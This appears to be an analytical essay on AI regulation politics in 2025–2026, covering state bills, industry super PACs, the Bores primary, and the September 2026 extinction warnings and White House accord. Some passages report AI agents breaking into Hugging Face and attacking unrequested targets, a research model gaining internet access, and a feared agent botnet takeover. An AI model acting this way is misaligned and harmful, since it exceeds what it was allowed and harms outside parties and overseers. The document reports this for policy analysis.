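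New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores drafted it to address harms that killed more than a hundred people or cost more than $1 billion, as Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) recounted. He wanted to prevent AI companies from behaving like the tobacco companies that knew their products caused cancer and denied it. He discussed the bill with people in the industry and dropped some of the provisions they most disliked, including outside audits. It passed by huge margins in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. Large AI companies must now report on their safeguards against disasters that could injure more than 50 people, such as an attack on nuclear power plants or an engineered virus, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family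 feud*. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, had opposed the original bill but accepted this version, so it was apparently willing to accept a law about catastrophe if the requirements were light enough.

### Children, discrimination and data centers

On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Technology trade groups had lobbied against AB 1064, and Newsom said it was so broad that it might keep minors from using chatbots altogether. AB 1064 was not about extinction, yet he treated the two child-safety bills much as he had treated Wiener's two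 bills, signing the one that was easier for companies to comply with.

Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, addressed the sort of harm that critics of extinction talk wanted legislators to put first. Technology companies lobbied against it, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

The largest fight was over preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have applied to laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring as well as catastrophic risks, which gave many groups a reason to oppose it, including governors and attorneys general from both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but soon abandoned it, saying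 it would leave children, musicians and conservatives exposed to large technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was bound to fail. But the outcome shows how a coalition built on concrete harms can also protect laws about catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act might have been unenforceable if Blackburn had stuck to the compromise.

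President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. He set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. He also told them to leave alone state laws on child safety and most of those on data centers, but made no exception for laws about catastrophic risk. This is some of the best evidence that framing a law around concrete harms protects it. Trump evidently thought that attacking state protections for children would hurt him more than attacking SB 53.

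Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He kept talking about the issue, criticised the super PACs, and won election to the state senate.

Local campaigns against data centers have been more successful than almost any other effort to restrain the industry, as the 40 ballot measures of November 2026 showed. But the issue doesn't always decide an election. In June, Representative Blake Moore of Utah beat a Republican challenger who had attacked him over a huge proposed data center. Moore stressed national security and said local communities should have a say over water, but he didn't directly oppose the project.

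### From safety to security

On 11 February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Safety had been the subject of the first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

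Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Both bodies kept the work most relevant to catastrophe. The British institute kept testing whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and it added a team on criminal misuse. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, so the institute was still concerned about loss of control after its name changed. Lutnick's center kept testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained new tasks, such as assessing foreign AI systems and resisting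 foreign rules that would burden American companies.

Work on bias and fairness fared worse. The British government said that its renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March 2025 the American institute's parent agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the terms of its agreements with outside researchers. The critics of 2023 had feared that talk of extinction would push bias and fairness aside. These subjects lost priority under a security framing, and in the United States under an administration that was also hostile to the word "safety".

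Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so companies had little reason to fight them. Companies did fight export controls on chips, which are binding. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, mainly to keep the chips from reaching China. Nvidia, the leading seller, opposed the rule, and the Trump administration cancelled it in May. When senators proposed giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones, Nvidia said the cancelled rule had been based on "doomer science fiction". In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to sell there, in return for 25% of the revenue.

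The security framing therefore preserved a testing programme, but a binding rule with the same framing still drew the label "doomer" and opposition from the company it hurt most.

### Did industry also fight bills that never mentioned extinction?

| Measure | Main framing | How binding | Main opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Catastrophe | Safety plans, audits, shutdown ability, liability | AI companies, investors, several House Democrats | Newsom vetoed it |
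| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophe and transparency | Disclosure and incident reports | Some companies and trade groups, but not Anthropic | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Catastrophe | Disclosure and incident reports after amendment | Leading the Future, until the amendments | Hochul signed it |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Harm to children | Disclosure and suicide procedures | Weaker than for AB 1064 | Newsom signed it |
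| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Harm to children | Ban on some chatbots for minors | Technology trade groups | Newsom vetoed it |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Discrimination | Duty to guard against bias | Technology companies | Legislators postponed it |
| Local measures on data centers, 2026 | Concrete harm | Varied | Developers | Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 |
| Worldwide chip rule, 2025 | Security | Licences and limits on sales | Nvidia | Trump administration cancelled it |
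| Renamed safety institutes, 2025 | Security | Voluntary testing | Little | Both survived |

The table can't isolate the effect of framing, because the measures also differ in other ways, including their year, their authors, the companies they affected and how much they demanded. Newsom alone accounts for four of the nine outcomes. Nobody tried a strict catastrophe law and an equally strict child-safety law in the same legislature in the same year.

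Still, companies fought nearly every proposal that would have restricted what they could sell, whatever reason its supporters gave, and their opposition weakened when legislators settled for disclosure requirements. The interest explanation predicts roughly this pattern. The data center measures are an exception in that voters decided them directly, so developers had no governor to persuade.

Companies also spent money on much more than the dispute over extinction. Meta launched its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to KION, a California television station. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a count reported in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Much of that money presumably went to matters unrelated to AI safety.

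### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future got its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent heavily against politicians who wanted to regulate the industry, such as Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. Josh Vlasto, who speaks for Fairshake, also helps run Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz funded both. Fairshake opposed Brown even though he had not warned that cryptocurrency could cause human extinction, so some of the same investors would probably have set up an AI super PAC even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

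In November 2025 the network announced that its first target would be Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It said that laws like his RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. In its first ad against him, in December, the network claimed that the act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, crush innovation, cost jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and funder of effective altruism who is in prison for fraud, and asked whether he and Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The network therefore did attack Bores over AI at first, but it posed as a supporter of AI safety when it did so.

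Six weeks later the group changed the subject with a second ad, in which it accused Bores of making money from technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores said that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had quit over it. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. By late January the group had recorded nearly $120,000 of spending on the first ad and $326,000 on the second, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). By June it was using another ad to call Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

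Vlasto used the label "doomer" with journalists. He told Politico that Bores was part of a "doomer" ecosystem, and when City & State asked about the ICE ad, he accused Bores of appeasing "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". In the ads that these journalists described, though, Leading the Future did not call Bores a doomer. The group evidently thought the word was useful with reporters, donors and politicians, who follow the dispute, but that other attacks would work better on Manhattan Democrats.

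One explanation is that attacking AI safety would have backfired. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which surveyed likely voters in closely contested House districts in January and February, found that 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 8% preferred no regulation. Other pollsters found large majorities too. Vlasto explained the ICE ad more simply, saying the issue would be potent in a Democratic primary.

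Groups on the other side also avoided the subject. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026) reported that early ads from both networks were about immigration, Trump and health care, not AI. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, said that AI wasn't the first thing on every voter's mind. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found AI super PACs running ads in Texas that did not mention the technology. Both sides' silence suggests that AI was a low priority for voters, which fits the polls. It is weaker evidence that voters would have disliked either side's position.

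### What the Bores result showed

Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the primary on 23 June. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, yet Leading the Future had not campaigned against him in the same way. Before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Public First would win either way. Voters were therefore choosing between two leading candidates who both supported AI safety laws.

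The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First and other allies also spent millions promoting him, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from the attacks. That spending also led rivals to accuse him of being a pawn in a war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

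The campaign did make AI more prominent. Eric Neyman, who urged people to donate to Bores, had expected him to say little about AI because voters cared little about it. Neyman (2026) wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that this changed when the super PAC targeted Bores. So in this race, opposition came before much of the publicity, whereas the publicity explanation assumes the reverse.

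Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about any one seat. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who keeps in touch with about 20 colleagues working on technology, told Politico that the pressure had made them want to help one another but was also "terrifying". Election results would not show whether any of them had quietly given up on a bill.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They were far more cautious in the general election. Shortly before the vote, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hatred of data centers and of systems whose makers say they will "automate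 jobs and maybe kill us all". In his view, the industry's own warnings had become a liability to it.

In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. Stan also reported that Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

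By the morning after the election, candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The results show that AI money couldn't reliably buy close races, but not that voters were rewarding candidates who wanted stricter rules, still less candidates who warned of extinction. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). It was also a good year for Democrats, and Republicans backed by Public First lost along with those backed by Leading the Future.

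### Talking to voters and lawmakers about AI risk

A few volunteers have raised the danger with voters. One of them, who had spent about 160 hours canvassing for candidates since 2020, worked around five shifts for Bores in early 2026. About nine in ten voters who talked to this volunteer stayed for a full conversation about AI, and they showed far more interest than the volunteer had seen on other issues. The script included phrases such as "we could lose control over it" but nothing about extinction.

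That report was encouraging, but it relied on the volunteer's own judgment of who had been persuaded. The district is among the richest and most Democratic in the country, and people who stop for a canvasser are unusually willing to talk. Voters may also have understood "losing control" differently. Someone whose employer or landlord uses AI could take it to mean that ordinary people have no say in how powerful organisations use these systems.

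Another volunteer surveyed 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey, about half of them at their doors. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on developing superhuman AI, only two wanted it to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible. But the surveyor often chose which answers to read out, and many people misunderstood a question about whether they would vote for a politician who wanted limits on AI. The survey is much weaker evidence about votes than the randomised study of candidates' positions.

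ControlAI has taken the extinction framing directly to British lawmakers. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff briefed more than 70 of them from both houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most knew little about the subject beforehand. The group asked them to support a public statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers had supported it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

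Few of these politicians seem to have found the message too strange to sign. But ControlAI was reporting its own success, and lawmakers who thought the idea absurd may have declined to meet. Signing also carried very little political risk compared with voting for a law that companies were fighting. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

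## The September 2026 extinction warnings and the White House response

In September 2026, two months before an election, a warning that AI could kill everyone became a leading political story in the United States. Researchers had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, but none had reached nearly as many people or drawn a reply from the president. Comparing these departures is the closest thing to a natural test of the publicity explanation, because similar warnings reached audiences of very different sizes.

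### Four resignations

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Constantin reported that he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his thread had 173 million views by 25 September. The table lists his departure alongside three others that Lichtenberg discussed.

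| Researcher | Left | Public warning | Views | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | General AI might come much sooner than he had thought | No comparable post; he spoke to The New York Times | People cited him for years, but there was little public anger at AI to build on |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | 6.1 million | Much of the public saw OpenAI's troubles as an internal company story |
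| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million | About 5,000 reposts in two days |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are gambling with everyone's lives | 173 million | Support from colleagues, alarm in both parties, attacks from the president |

The view counts overstate how many people saw the posts. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people, but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and many people will have seen Coxon's more than once. Still, the gap between his view count and the others' is far too large for repeat views to explain.

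Coxon's reputation can't explain it either. Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in the field, while Coxon had spent about three years in AI research and only about four months at Anthropic.

Sharma's and Coxon's resignations are the most comparable, since they left the same company seven months apart. The opponents of AI safety were already organised when Sharma left in February. Leading the Future was funded, and David Sacks had been attacking "doomers" for half a year. They could have responded to Sharma, but Lichtenberg found no political response to his resignation like the one to Coxon's. The publicity explanation predicts this difference, because opponents had little reason to answer a warning that few voters had seen.

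But a lot had changed in those seven months. Majorities had turned against data centers, and in the first quarter of the year local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. In April, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) had already described growing public anger at AI. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave people a real event to connect with the idea of losing control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning to go public.

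Any of these changes could have made people more willing to share Coxon's post and opponents more willing to fight it. His message was also more specific than Sharma's, since he named two companies and a deadline. Four resignations are too few to tell so many possible causes apart.

### From the post to the "hoax"

Coxon's colleagues made his claim much harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing center, said recent progress had led him to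 see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Cruz had been the leading supporter of the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so his first reaction is some evidence that extinction talk doesn't automatically repel Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

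On 10 September President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and that the American lead over China was about a year. The next day Strom (2026) asked about the motives behind the alarm in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, on the conservative site Hot Air. Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In had suggested the same week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

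On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI progress (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). People were therefore already alleging that the panic was manufactured before the head of any leading company had responded to Coxon with a plan. This counts against the idea that Amodei's proposal set off the hostility, although opponents already had Sanders's planned bill and a July letter from AI company staff to worry about.

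Trump responded on a visit to Ireland on 13 September, calling people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On 14 September he posted that the claim that AI would take over the world "is a Hoax", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third pushback in three days. Later that day Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

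Trump also made the issue partisan. In *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he accuses Democrats of stoking the panic and groups it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Vice President J.D. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Similar cues from party leaders may have helped divide voters over climate change.

Republican leaders did not all agree, though. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported that the administration was quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

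### The critics' case

Trump's best argument was to ask when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, according to The Next Web's *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (2026). AI leaders might do so because they believe their own warnings, or because they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. Sacks favoured something like the second explanation, which would explain why he and his co-hosts mentioned open-source AI. Companies that sell access to their models lose business to models that anyone can download, and strict rules might be hardest on the people who release those.

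Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks went further on 16 September and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported in TechCrunch that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. That was almost a year before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's wording can't have caused the suspicion.

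The known facts are evidence against an orchestrated resignation, but they don't rule it out. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had given up his shares, and he left two months before they would have vested. He had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he could still have planned the post with campaigners. Amodei published a long essay four days later, which may look suspicious, but he said that events over the summer had changed his mind, and the same events could have alarmed both men.

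Wang (2026) made the fullest accusation on 29 October in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, working through political committees, charities, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Such organisations exist, and many of them want stricter rules. But all campaigns involve planning, and in years of planning these groups had never before produced a post with 173 million views.

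Other critics objected to the people who would do the supervising. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety is coming to resemble what the foundation calls the "censorship industry", in which supposedly neutral experts with partisan views used public fears to gain power over social media. Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The foundation objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. Her views on immigration don't affect whether METR's tests are accurate, but it is reasonable to ask who chooses the evaluators and who they answer to.

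Karpf (2026), who wants AI regulation, asked much the same thing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why anyone should trust the company winning the race to set the pace. A slowdown can benefit the leader, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic committed to his first step without waiting for anyone else, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

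The argument that doom is a sales pitch also returned in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, pointed out that investors had bet enormous sums on AI before it had a proven business model. He argued that those bets pay off only if people bring AI into every part of their lives, which they will do only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful. Warnings that AI could end civilisation suggest that it can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Serazio accepted that the risks could be real but wrote that the talk works as advertising whether or not anyone intends it to.

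Serazio's argument doesn't depend on bad faith, so Coxon's lost shares don't rebut it. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for doubting the warning. It also fits poorly with Trump's argument that what the companies were asking for could ruin them, since Serazio thought the way they talked was helping them sell. Both effects are possible, but anyone who uses both arguments should say which is larger.

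### Ten thousand posts

Tyler Johnston accused the people alleging a hidden campaign of running one themselves. He runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, and he published his analysis on Model Republic, a site tied to the nonprofit. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

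Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thought Amodei's essay had probably drawn attention to METR. The most active accounts included Leading the Future and its backer Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, the White House, and two other groups opposed to regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House had also reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

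He concluded that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the backlash "to a large extent". His evidence shows that people with a stake in the outcome were posting a lot, but not what share of the hostility came from them, because he selected accounts that made these arguments. Some of the busiest had no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". The accounts also included a few critics on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. He also counted the liability argument as a "line of attack", which groups an ordinary policy view with personal abuse.

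The spike doesn't show coordination either. People who dislike AI regulation would all have seen the same viral post and could have become angry on the same day without consulting one another. Better evidence of coordination would be payments, shared instructions, or several people using identical phrases that had not already appeared in public.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group that does not reveal its donors and is connected to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. These campaigns had been running for more than a year, so opponents could already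 buy such posts before Coxon resigned, but this does not show that anyone bought them to use against him.

Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups were also trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public. He and Wang reasoned in much the same way, inferring a plan from money and shared connections. This reasoning is about equally weak in both cases, because paid or coordinated messages can still be sincere and true.

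### "Pacing" instead of "pause"

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry who wanted more caution had stopped using the vocabulary of 2023. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among those who signed the July staff letter on "deliberately pacing" development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as continuing to train models while taking enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that companies had done so. Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is mostly the security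 framing, since a reader could accept the example without believing that anyone would die.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
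3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous models, and he compared doing so to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought models were worth studying by 2026, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

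That is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause mainly for laboratory research. It is less convincing against the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted to use the time to set up shared safety rules, auditors and regulators. That work depends much less on how capable the models are, and governments could have started it in 2023.

Meanwhile, OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause was meant to fix one company's security, and it did not disrupt business. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its annual developer conference.

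On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

| Proposal or action | Would training stop? | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
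| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes, for at least six months above GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they failed |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Not by itself; it asked for the means to slow down | US government and companies |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No, but progress would slow | Companies first, then governments |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Yes, for 11 days | OpenAI |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Possibly, at each limit, until safeguards were adequate | Agreement among laboratories |

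Whether a proposal is called a pause doesn't reliably show how strict it is. Altman and Brockman avoided asking for a halt, but their proposal is in effect a conditional pause call. A company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit, possibly for much longer than six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He still wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

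### What the softer word achieved

Amodei's careful wording did not protect him from attack. Two days after his essay appeared, Trump named him in posts dismissing the fear of AI "destroying Humanity", a much stronger claim than the one in Amodei's main example. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that, by 24 September, Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of "doomerism". The Foundation for Freedom Online targeted his mildest proposal, to let outside evaluators into companies, by comparing it to censorship.

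Running a company did not protect him either, and it may have made things worse. Trump's question about motives and Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself only work against someone with a business to lose. An academic proposing the same three steps would have avoided both complaints but would have had far fewer readers.

Altman and Elon Musk had also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but the effort that Curi and Caputo described targeted Amodei. One likely reason is that Anthropic was funding the super PACs on the other side of the election. If so, he was attacked more for his political alliances than for what he had written.

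The White House then changed its approach. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes Amodei going from the target of a smear campaign to a guest at a private dinner with Trump. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary, and it mentions future laws only vaguely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start", while Sacks credits Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

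Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to his first one, and he praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, had thus accepted part of the proposed remedy, in the form that burdened companies least. Governors had similarly signed bills on catastrophic risk that mostly required disclosure. Trump's response suggests that he mainly objected to a slowdown and binding rules, and would accept outside checks if companies agreed to them voluntarily.

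It is less clear how much the soft wording contributed. Trump had other reasons to want an agreement, since he faced an election and what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The companies also had bargaining power that no campaign group has, and Trump would probably not have invited a nonprofit to dinner if it had proposed the same checks in the same words.

Altman and Brockman had a different kind of protection. Brockman is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, so the best-funded opponents of AI regulation would have had to attack one of their own backers. The early criticism of their plan was technical and concerned their suggestion to measure a model's ability by perplexity, meaning how well it predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much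 of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. A company could then make its models more capable without making them much better at predicting text, and the limit would not stop it.
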